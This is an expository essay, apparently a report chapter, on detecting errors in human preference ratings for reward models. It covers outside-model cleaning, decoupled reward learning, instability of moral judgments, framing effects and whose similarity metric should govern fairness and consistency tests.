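There is evidence that second opinions on human preference data should come from outside that data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method trained eight reward models on the suspect data, identical except for their random starting points. It then averaged their scores and removed the pairs in which the preferred answer had the smallest advantage. Another method used six public reward models and removed a pair when more than half of them favoured the answer people had rejected.

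Yeh and Li then trained a language model on each cleaned dataset, and a separate reward model scored its answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Eight models trained on the same data | Majority of six outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

The outside models did better on all four datasets, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of several cut-offs for the other method. The eight models were trained on the same mistakes, so agreement among them was weak evidence that a rating was right. The results also depended on how Yeh and Li combined the outside models' judgments. When they removed only the pairs on which all six outside models disagreed with people, results were worse than with no cleaning on three of the four datasets.

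Removing suspect pairs also usually worked better than reversing them. Many of these pairs had vague or empty prompts, so there was no good reason to prefer either answer.

These are comparisons of reward models rather than distances, and the final scores also come from a reward model. If the six outside models and the judge all score long or flattering answers higher, cleaning will remove the ratings of people who prefer other answers, and the scores will go up. Adding more models won't reveal an error they all share. Yeh and Li point out that nobody knows the correct labels, so they can't count how many errors each method missed or how many good ratings it threw away.

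### A separate source of reward

The remaining option is to learn about the same situation from another source, as when a person in the kitchen tells the robot what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning.

Their smallest example has two states, with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states gives corrupt readings. Both states give the agent the same report, that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. The report must be right, because it could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent gets a reading only for the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading might be corrupt, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

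In larger environments, an agent can determine a state's reward by majority vote if it has readings from enough places, or from a single reading taken in a place known to be safe. Everitt and colleagues think stories could provide enough readings for a vote, because an agent almost anywhere can hear a story about almost any situation. A supervisor's careful evaluation could be the safe reading if the agent receives it somewhere safe, such as the laboratory. Watching an expert act is less reliable, because each action gives information only about the states the expert could soon reach.

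The designer could also learn the distance for a spike test from one source and use it to test ratings from another. An error in the ratings alone could then no longer stretch the distance and hide the resulting spike.

This works best for faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor. A prejudice depends on what people are judging, and it may be the same wherever the agent is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror-world problem remains if every source is corrupt in the same consistent way. If flattery misleads the raters, the supervisor and the people who write the stories, their agreement will make the error look like the truth. For a business plan, a more independent source would be the company's accounts a few years later, since flattering the owner doesn't increase sales.

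## How much human inconsistency is noise, and how much is a real jump in value?

Even when the distance is defined independently of the ratings, a violation of the smoothness condition doesn't prove that a rating is wrong. There are three possible explanations, and the spike test treats them alike. The rater may have been inconsistent and might give a different answer tomorrow. The distance may leave out a difference that the rater was right to care about. Or the value may really change abruptly between the two situations, in which case both ratings are correct.

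### Asking the same person again

The simplest way to measure inconsistency is to ask the same person the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with choices about kidney transplants. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. In the second of two studies, the descriptions covered each patient's expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and weight. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks, and six of the choices came up in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise.

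The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, and the analysis covered the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Consistency on each repeated choice was measured as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they picked most often. Where almost everyone favoured the same patient, this share was about 99% in both studies. For the three controversial choices in the second study it was 86% to 88%, and only five of the 52 people never wavered on any of the six choices. According to the abstract, answers to controversial choices changed about 10% to 18% of the time. The detailed results are slightly lower, at 12% to 14% in the second study and 5% to 10% in the first, where two of the three "controversial" choices did not divide people much.

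These figures make people look steadier than they would in an ordinary survey. The measure can't fall below 50%, even for someone who answers by tossing a coin. If a person picks their usual patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent, two of their answers will conflict 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Asking three times and taking the majority would give the person's usual answer about 95% of the time, but most preference datasets contain only one answer per person for each item.

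No distance over the patients' features can remove this variation, because the patients are the same on both days. Any such distance is zero, so the smoothness condition allows no difference between the answers.

### Close calls and changes of mind

Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. In the second study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one of the controversial choices, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since people were 99% consistent on one choice where the patients differed in all five features.

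How close the choice was mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. People answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial choices.

Some of the wavering may therefore involve only tiny changes in value. If someone values one patient at 5.1 and the other at 5.0, and both values drift by a few tenths from day to day, the choice will often flip. Other people may be indifferent and pick at random, which is a consistent policy even though the answers vary. A designer could avoid some of this apparent inconsistency by asking for ratings instead of choices.

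But ratings can move a long way too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", and answered again six to eight days later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% switched sides. The average switch was 3.56 points out of a possible 6, so many of these switches were not between answers near the midpoint.

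A change of mind may reflect a better reason rather than an error. If so, the new answer should last, so the researchers asked a third time. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again. Those who reported changing their mind after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only 19% of the switches. Most of the switching therefore looks like noise, at least over a week or two.

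A designer could build this noise into the test by allowing a margin *τ*:

|*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *τ*.

Repeated ratings of identical items would show how large the margin *τ* needs to be. But a margin wide enough to allow for the average switch in these dilemmas would cover more than half the scale, and the test would then miss most real errors. Averaging several ratings of each item is more expensive but keeps the margin small.

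### Later studies

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Some of the researchers also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. Answers changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

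The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Some people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what mattered most to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

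Comparing models can also exaggerate how much people change. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible choices, compared with 73% for models of different people. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models of different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time, so some of the disagreement between a real person's sessions came from the modelling.

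Evidence about chatbot answers is thinner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of answers, then repeat the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were consistent in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models only on the strong preferences. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close calls, which, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, carry the most information about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other.

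Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which one person had given very different scores to an identical exchange with a chatbot. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. For example, the same person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the sample doesn't show how common such inconsistency is.

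Averaging may not remove all of this noise. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave prompts ratings about 13 points lower than the others did. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be arithmetic, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

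### The same outcome in different words

People also give different answers when only the wording changes (a *framing effect*), much as reward models do with paraphrases. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Only 22% of another group chose it when they read that 400 people would die, although the outcome was the same.

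If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have changed their answer with the wording. Comparing groups can't give the exact share, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that all earlier experiments on moral framing had this limitation, so they tested four kinds of framing on the same people instead. In *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that the act people judged more moral could also change with the type of question.

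A designer who wants to correct framing effects first has to decide which differences are only differences in wording. PluriHarms shows how much depends on this. Among the comparisons between similar prompts, 219 had a gap of more than 15 points:

| Type of gap | Number | Share of the 219 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that the researchers considered equivalent | 82 | 37% |
| Different prompts, with the worse one rated more harmful | 106 | 48% |
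| Different prompts, with the worse one rated less harmful | 31 | 14% |

So nearly half of the apparent inconsistencies were in the direction the researchers thought correct. This count uses the definitions in the paper's appendix, because those in the main text don't fit the totals. With only seven pairs of prompts, the shares could be very different elsewhere, but a raw count of jumps can overstate noise.

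The researchers' own decisions about equivalence are also open to question. Two prompts asked about household objects that people use to injure themselves, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one less harmful because it added that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. Another two asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and the researchers treated these as equivalent even though one specified "without exploiting them". One rater gave the prompt with that reassurance a 93 and the other prompt a 12. Those scores are hard to defend whether or not the reassurance makes the prompt less harmful, but rating the reassuring prompt slightly lower than the other would have been reasonable.

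*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, points out that judging a factor morally irrelevant requires a moral theory, but that some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. Whether an outcome is described as "200 will live" or "400 will die" is presumably one of them.

### How finely to describe an outcome

The philosopher John Broome examined the same difficulty in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Broome's example of Maurice, who has three possible holidays. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering.

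These preferences form a cycle, and no set of values can fit them, because home would have to be worth more than Rome, Rome more than mountaineering, and mountaineering more than home. They break *transitivity*, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

Maurice replies that staying at home isn't the same outcome in both cases. If he turns down mountaineering to stay at home, he looks like a coward, but nobody thinks him a coward for turning down Rome. Once his description separates the two, the values fit:

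| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

In the spike test, the same issue is how to measure distance. The two ways of staying at home are 3 points apart in value. If the measure doesn't count what Maurice turned down, they are at distance zero and one of the values looks corrupt. If turning down mountaineering adds at least 3 units of distance, both values pass.

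Broome worries that this defence works for anyone. If we label each of the three holidays with the option Maurice turned down, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one of his three choices, so no cycle is possible whatever he chooses. Someone who wavers over the kidneys could likewise claim that giving a kidney to the first patient on Monday is a different outcome from doing so on Tuesday. Transitivity then rules out nothing, and neither does the smoothness condition. Räz found the same problem for fairness when records are detailed enough to single everyone out.

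Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another version lets them count as different but requires people to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. For the spike test, both versions put two outcomes at distance zero when their difference doesn't justify a preference. The day of the week doesn't justify giving a kidney to a different patient, so the wavering remains inconsistent. Whether Maurice's cycle is acceptable depends on whether looking like a coward is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other.

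The rule needs someone to judge which preferences are justified. Broome makes this point against the view, associated with David Hume, that reason requires only that our preferences be consistent with one another. He argues that a requirement of consistency rules out no preferences unless some preferences are irrational in themselves.

James Dreier defends the Humean view by appealing to Maurice's own concerns. If Maurice cares about what he is turning down, he should be able to imagine preferring home without the cowardice to mountaineering, even though nobody can offer him that choice. If he simply hadn't noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational. Mamou objects that this check can miss good reasons. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but for her the trip to Rome is different when she knows she could have stayed at home, because she then gets homesick. Asking her about cowardice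 and mountaineering would not reveal this reason. A designer who consults raters about a suspicious pair should therefore ask an open question rather than suggest a difference and see whether they agree.

### When the value itself jumps

Sometimes a small change in a description should change the verdict completely. Suppose a volunteer agrees to let researchers film an interview, but asks them to stop after the third minute. For each minute, a rater scores the decision to keep filming on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows each rating's total excess over the limit, first with the distance between two decisions measured in minutes.

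| Minute | Volunteer consents | Rating | Total excess, counting minutes only | Total excess, if a difference in consent adds 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | No | 2 | 6 | 0 |

All six ratings are reasonable. But if the detection algorithm works down the list from the largest total, it marks five of them as corrupt, because each still conflicts with an unmarked rating when the algorithm reaches it. A version that recalculated the totals after each removal would stop after three, having deleted every rating from before the withdrawal or every rating from after it. Either way, the learner would lose the evidence that consent matters.

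Loosening the limit doesn't help. Decisions made one second before and one second after the withdrawal are only a thirtieth of a minute apart, but their ratings still differ by 6 points. To let that pair pass, the designer would have to multiply the distances by 180, and the test would then permit any ratings for decisions a minute apart.

A defender of smoothness can reply that withdrawing consent isn't a small change, even if it takes few words to describe. That is right, and the last column shows that the jump disappears once the distance includes consent. On this view, every real jump in value means that the distance is missing a feature. Supervenience guarantees that such a feature exists, but the designer still has to know about it beforehand.

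Other apparent jumps occur only in the verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that it can be right to keep one promise and break another if keeping the second would cause great harm. As the harm increases, the case for keeping the promise may weaken gradually until breaking it becomes the better option. A yes-or-no answer flips at that point even though the value has barely changed. Graded ratings would change smoothly in this case, but they would still jump when the volunteer withdraws consent.

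Noise can also hide a real boundary. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to leave a child home alone below a certain age and fine above it, but sets that age at 10 on some days and 12 on others. If they rate it 2 when they think it is wrong and 8 when they think it is fine, their average rating for an 11-year-old will be about 5. Their average ratings then seem to rise fairly gradually with age, even though they draw a sharp line on any given day. Averaging repeated answers is the best remedy for inconsistency, but it can blur the point where a value changes.

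### Making room for exceptions

The simplest repair is to write known boundaries into the distance. Let *s*(*x*) be 1 if situation *x* is past the boundary and 0 if it isn't, and let *J* be the largest jump that the designer is willing to allow there. The new distance is

*d*′(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) + *J* |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)|.

In the filming example, *J* is 6. The test loses little sensitivity, because it still compares ratings on the same side as strictly as before. If the rater overlooks the withdrawal and gives minute 5 an 8, the test flags that rating because it clashes with those for minutes 4 and 6. The test should work well for consent, legal limits and safety rules, which people can list in advance. It works less well if particularists are right that an unlimited number of features can change a moral verdict.

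A designer who doesn't know how large the jump should be can require smoothness only within regions and set no limit on the gaps between them. But the test then needs several ratings in each region. If the volunteer's withdrawal came just before the end of the interview, there might be only one rating after it, with nothing to compare it to. A designer who drew a new region around every surprising rating would also bring back Broome's problem, because every rating would pass.

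We can't reliably find unknown boundaries from the ratings alone, because a real boundary and a shared bias can both produce two groups of ratings that are each consistent. Consent can create such a gap, and so can a bias towards flattering reviews of business plans. We can't tell from the pattern that consent is a good reason for the gap and flattery isn't.

The remaining option is to ask people. When the test marks a rating, the designer could show the rater the same item some days later, without the old score. If the new score is very different, the original was probably unsteady, and a few more repetitions would give a better estimate. If the score stays about the same, the designer could show the rater both situations side by side and ask why one is better, as in the search for reflective equilibrium. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding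 a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical terms. That person would probably correct the 0 after seeing the two together. The rater of the filmed interview would instead point out that the volunteer had asked the researchers to stop.

This takes more work than deleting ratings automatically, and it won't catch everything. A rater who always favours flattery will give the same score the second time, and may well have a reason ready. People can also invent a justification when asked, so a designer should check whether the reason fits the rater's other ratings.

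## Whose judgement counts when people disagree about what is similar

When a rater explains why two flagged situations deserve different ratings, someone else may think the explanation is irrelevant. Both people may be honest and have thought carefully, but disagree about which differences matter. We will then find different errors depending on whose answers we use to build the distance.

### Experts and novices

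The classic evidence is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike.

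Novices and experts each sorted the problems into about eight or nine categories per person, but only five of the 20 distinct categories appeared in both groups. When asked to sort the problems again, people in both groups did so almost as they had the first time. The novices' answers were therefore not careless, and averaging their repeated answers would not have produced the experts' categories.

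Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the same objects could call for different laws. One pair was identical except for the final question, which changed the law needed. A novice sorted these problems by object, while a physics professor sorted them by law and disagreed with the researchers about only one problem. But the researchers describe just one person at each level of training. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three introductory classes. Their results contrast with the original ones, so the line between beginners and experts may be less sharp than the first study suggests.

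Chi and colleagues also set a standard of relevance by telling people to sort by method of solution, which the experts knew more about. People who judge whether two moral choices are alike have no such instruction.

### Differences between ordinary people

People with similar training disagree too. Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin (*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, 2023). Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician twice, and their two answers to a question matched 88% of the time.

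Agreement between two random people was only 50%, which the researchers interpret as an even chance of agreeing. This figure can't be the plain share of matching answers, because it falls as low as 33% for some concepts, and random pairs of people choosing between two options match about half the time or more, however divided the population is.

In a separate analysis that gives better evidence, the researchers grouped people who answered alike, allowing for inconsistency in each person's answers. They estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of each concept exist in the population. The chance that two random people shared the same version was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

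Most people didn't realise this. Marti and colleagues also asked them to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The guesses averaged about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. Designers who rely on their own sense of which situations are obviously alike will probably overestimate agreement in the same way.

Neither study compared cultures. Marti and colleagues describe their participants as relatively homogeneous and think cultural comparisons may reveal more variety. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) provide indirect support for this in *Dimensions of Disagreement*. They note that neural networks trained on the same data tend to develop similar internal distances, even from different random starting points, and suggest that people's concepts may therefore differ more because of their experience than because of their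 brains. If so, the similarity table that Wynn and colleagues collected from English speakers in the United States may not suit people elsewhere. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* also cites research on individual differences in how people think about social groups, war and taxes, topics closer to moral questions than animal concepts such as finches.

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) studied how people's judgments differ, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, people differed mainly in how much weight they gave to shared features, much as in Nosofsky's formula. For artworks, 28% of raters had tastes on the opposite side of an abstract-to-figurative scale from the population as a whole. This share was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, so it depends on who the raters are.

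People with opposite tastes can share the same measure of similarity, because the smoothness condition limits how much value changes between similar things, not whether it rises or falls. But the test has to compare each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. If a designer pools ratings from different people, an enthusiast's 9 for an abstract painting and a sceptic's 2 for a very similar one will look like a violation of smoothness.

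### Identical ratings, different errors

People can also agree on every rating but disagree about what is similar. Oktar and colleagues distinguish *divergence*, a difference in people's verdicts, from *misalignment*, a difference in how they represent what they are judging. Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted nearly the same planetary positions as those who put the Sun there, so their predictions alone hardly revealed the disagreement.

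Suppose Ana and Ben rate how acceptable four actions are, from 0 to 10, and give identical ratings. The actions are taking money from a supermarket, taking it from a market trader, and keeping money that either one handed over by mistake. Ana counts the difference between taking and keeping as 6 units, and the difference between the supermarket and the trader as only 1. Ben counts the first difference as 1 unit and the second as 6. When two actions differ in both ways, Ana and Ben each add the two distances.

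| Action | Rating from both | Total excess, Ana's distance | Total excess, Ben's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping £5 too much change from a supermarket | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Doing the same a week later | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeping £5 too much change from a market trader | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Taking £5 from a supermarket till | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The spike test marks the rating for the market trader when it uses Ana's distance, because she considers that case almost the same as the supermarket ones. When it uses Ben's distance, it marks the rating for the till instead. If a designer used Ben's distance to clean Ana's data, the program would delete a rating she stands by and keep the one she would want to correct.

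### Who could decide

For a system that serves only Ana, her own distance has the strongest claim, because the test is meant to find ratings that she would withdraw on reflection, and her view of what matters is the best guide to those. However, she may not know enough to see an important difference. Someone who thinks two pills are alike because they look alike will miss errors that a pharmacist would catch. The test would also miss a prejudice that appears in both her ratings and her similarity judgements.

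Domain experts can tell people what a difference leads to, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much the difference should count. Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. Botanists correctly call it a fruit, but the court held that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words, so the botanical classification wasn't the relevant one for a tax.

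That ruling favours the public, who also have a claim to a say when a system affects them. A program that helps a hospital set priorities will affect many patients who never rated anything, and they shouldn't need a medical degree to be heard. But members of the public don't all share one sense of similarity, and a majority may overlook a difference that matters greatly to a few people.

If nobody else decides what counts as similar, the developer decides by choosing an embedding. An embedding covers every pair of situations with little effort and applies the same standard to every rater, and outsiders can test it if the developer publishes it. The main weakness is that the developer may never have considered whether the differences the embedding picks up are the ones that matter. Developers may also benefit from a particular answer. Dwork and colleagues designed their fairness framework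 so that nobody has to trust the company that uses the classifier, which is one reason to have someone outside the company supply the metric.

These claims conflict less if different people decide different things. Experts could identify the factual differences between two situations, and each rater could decide how much those differences matter. The public could rule out differences that shouldn't count, such as race in many decisions. The developer would then be responsible for building and publishing the distance measure.

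### Ilvento's trusted arbiter

Research on fairness has gone furthest in working out how to derive a measure of similarity from people's judgements. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes consulting a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person without explicit biases who knows the field well enough to judge who is similar to whom. The arbiter only has to answer questions about particular people, and doesn't have to explain or define the metric.

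Some of these questions are easier than others. It is fairly natural to say whether applicant *a* is more like *b* or *c*, but hard to give consistent numbers for how far apart two applicants are. (*Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark that checks embeddings against human judgements, relies on comparisons for a similar reason, and has people compare one pair of items with another.) Ilvento's method therefore uses as few numerical questions as possible:

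1. Choose one person, *r*, as a reference point.
2. Use the easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from *r*.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from *r* to the first and last people on the sorted list.
4. If the two numbers are close, give everyone in between the same distance. Otherwise, split the list in half and repeat step 3 for each half.
5. Estimate the distance between any two people *x* and *y* as |*D*(*r*, *x*) − *D*(*r*, *y*)|, where *D* is the arbiter's distance.

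Sorting 1,000 applicants takes roughly 10,000 easy comparisons, and the arbiter then has to give relatively few numbers instead of one for every pair.

The triangle inequality ensures that the estimate in step 5 is never larger than the true distance, apart from a small rounding error. But it can be much smaller. If *x* and *y* are both 0.5 from *r*, the estimate is 0, even though *x* and *y* could be as much as 1 apart. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair.

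For fairness, underestimating distance is safe because it only makes the requirement stricter. In the spike test, it would cause false alarms, since two situations that the arbiter considers very different could be assigned a distance of zero. A designer who borrowed the method would need more reference points or would have to ask the arbiter about each flagged pair.

Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter or arbiters who all agree. Ilvento doesn't expect this to hold in practice and calls disagreement "a feature, not a bug". It may show that arbiters know about different groups, that society has no settled view, or that someone has made a mistake. For serious disagreements, Ilvento recommends discussion, which should be easier when people are arguing about two actual applicants than about fairness in general.

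Ilvento leaves open who the arbiters should be and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. The designer can still remove an arbiter later without wasting the others' work, by keeping a separate distance for each arbiter and combining the distances only at the end.

### Learning a distance from former jurors

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a metric from real people. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and American judges use it when deciding on bail. The researchers recruited 29 Americans who reported having served on a jury and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant read about the same 200 defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each was to reoffend within two years, and decided whether to grant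 each one bail.

Wang and colleagues assumed that two defendants were similar if a participant had given them the same or nearly the same risk rating, rather than asking participants to judge similarity directly. They trained three kinds of metric on 140 of the defendants. On the other 60, the learned metrics were slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting ratings, and clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's.

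This is a practical way to use existing records, but it doesn't suit the spike test, because a metric learned from ratings can absorb any racial bias in them. The ratings also measure only predicted risk, which is just part of what makes two defendants similar for a bail decision.

Participants' bail decisions depended on more than their estimates of risk. On average, participants granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5% of such defendants and at least one other granted it to none. So even if experts gave everyone the same accurate estimate of risk, people would still disagree about how much a difference in risk should matter.

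### Comparing people only within groups

Some comparisons are hard even for a well-informed judge. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, give the example of hiring academics. Successful researchers in machine learning usually have more citations than equally successful researchers in programming languages, so a recruiter can't compare them by raw citation counts. Lahoti and colleagues argue that people find it easier to compare candidates within a group than across groups, where widespread bias is more likely to mislead them.

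Their solution is to rank each group separately and then link candidates at the same level. A researcher in the top tenth of programming languages counts as similar to one in the top tenth of machine learning. A program then learns a new representation of the data that places linked candidates close together and keeps candidates with similar records near each other.

They tested this on simulated university applicants from two groups, one of which had inflated scores from advantages such as retaking tests. The new representation placed capable applicants from both groups together and predicted success better than the original data. But they had designed the simulation so that the two groups were equally able. If one group had been stronger on average, linking each group's top tenth would have treated unequal applicants as equals. The method still requires someone to judge that people at the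 same rank within their groups are equally deserving, but only once instead of for each pair.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people to name pairs of individuals who should be treated roughly equally, or pairs in which one person should do at least as well as the other. They then train the most accurate model consistent with those answers, without needing a full metric. For the spike test, the equal-treatment answers would identify some pairs at a distance near zero and leave the other distances undefined.

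### What averaging does

The obvious way to combine several people's distances is to average them. The result is still a metric. Each person's distances obey the triangle inequality, and averaging those inequalities gives the same inequality for the average distances.

However, the average may not match anyone's view. In the example with Ana and Ben, it puts each of the two differences at 3.5 units. The ratings for the trader and the till then clash with both supermarket ratings, and each of the four ratings has a total excess of 5. Ana and Ben could each identify one likely error, but under their average no rating looks more likely to be wrong than the others.

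Averaging can also hide a distinction that matters to a minority. Suppose ten people judge the distance between two desserts that differ only in whether the gelatine comes from pork. Nine put the distance at zero, and the tenth, who eats only halal food, puts it at 6, so the average is 0.6. If the tenth person rates the desserts 8 and 2, the 6-point gap is ten times what the average distance allows, and the test flags a sincere religious commitment as a likely mistake. Asking more people won't help if nine in ten of them see no difference.

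A designer could instead take the largest distance that anyone gives for each pair, as with distances for different contexts, so that the test flags only pairs that violate everyone's distance. This would protect the tenth person's ratings, but it would find no errors in Ana and Ben's example, and a single person who considers everything different could disable the test. Taking the smallest distance would flag every pair that violates at least one person's distance. Ilvento suggests this for small disagreements, but it can break the triangle inequality. Ana and Ben agree that the trader and the till are 7 units apart, but with the smallest distances, each is only 1 unit from the supermarket case.

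Researchers sometimes remove disagreement before combining people's answers. *AlignFace* (2026), which presents a learned measure of how similar faces look, discarded questions on which 30% to 70% of people chose the same face. This removes unclear questions, but also those on which two large groups consistently judge the faces differently.

### A different distance for each person

Dwork and colleagues also leave open whether different users could have different metrics. They imagine an online service offering a menu of metrics, each designed to stop certain attributes from affecting what the user sees. One difficulty is that other data may reveal those attributes without the user or the company realising it.

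Another problem is that fairness always involves comparing two people. Suppose Ana's metric puts her 0.1 from Ben, but Ben's puts them 0.5 apart. The company has to decide which number limits how differently it can treat them. Using the smaller number would satisfy both metrics, but then whoever chose the strictest metric would set the rule for everyone they were compared with.

The spike test avoids this difficulty when it compares a person's ratings only with each other. Collecting personal distances may not require many judgements from each person. Higashi's model starts from what many people's judgements have in common and needs only 10 to 20 judgements from a new person to adapt to them. In one dataset, people saw three faces and picked the odd one out. After 20 answers from a person, the model predicted that person's other choices correctly 65.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% for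 a model that ignored individual differences.

That is a modest improvement, and the datasets covered subjects such as faces, art and jokes rather than moral choices. Higashi also found that what the model learned about a person did not encode the demographic details they had reported, so a designer probably can't save effort by using the same distance measure for everyone of the same age or sex.

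Personal distances still won't produce a shared set of values. After correcting the ratings that conflict with their own distances, Ana may think it acceptable to keep the trader's money, and Ben may think it acceptable to take money from the till. Each set of ratings is now consistent, but a system that serves them both needs one rule for each case. Ilvento suggests that where society has no consensus about similarity, it may be better to use a fair procedure for making the decision than to try to derive fairness from the outcomes.
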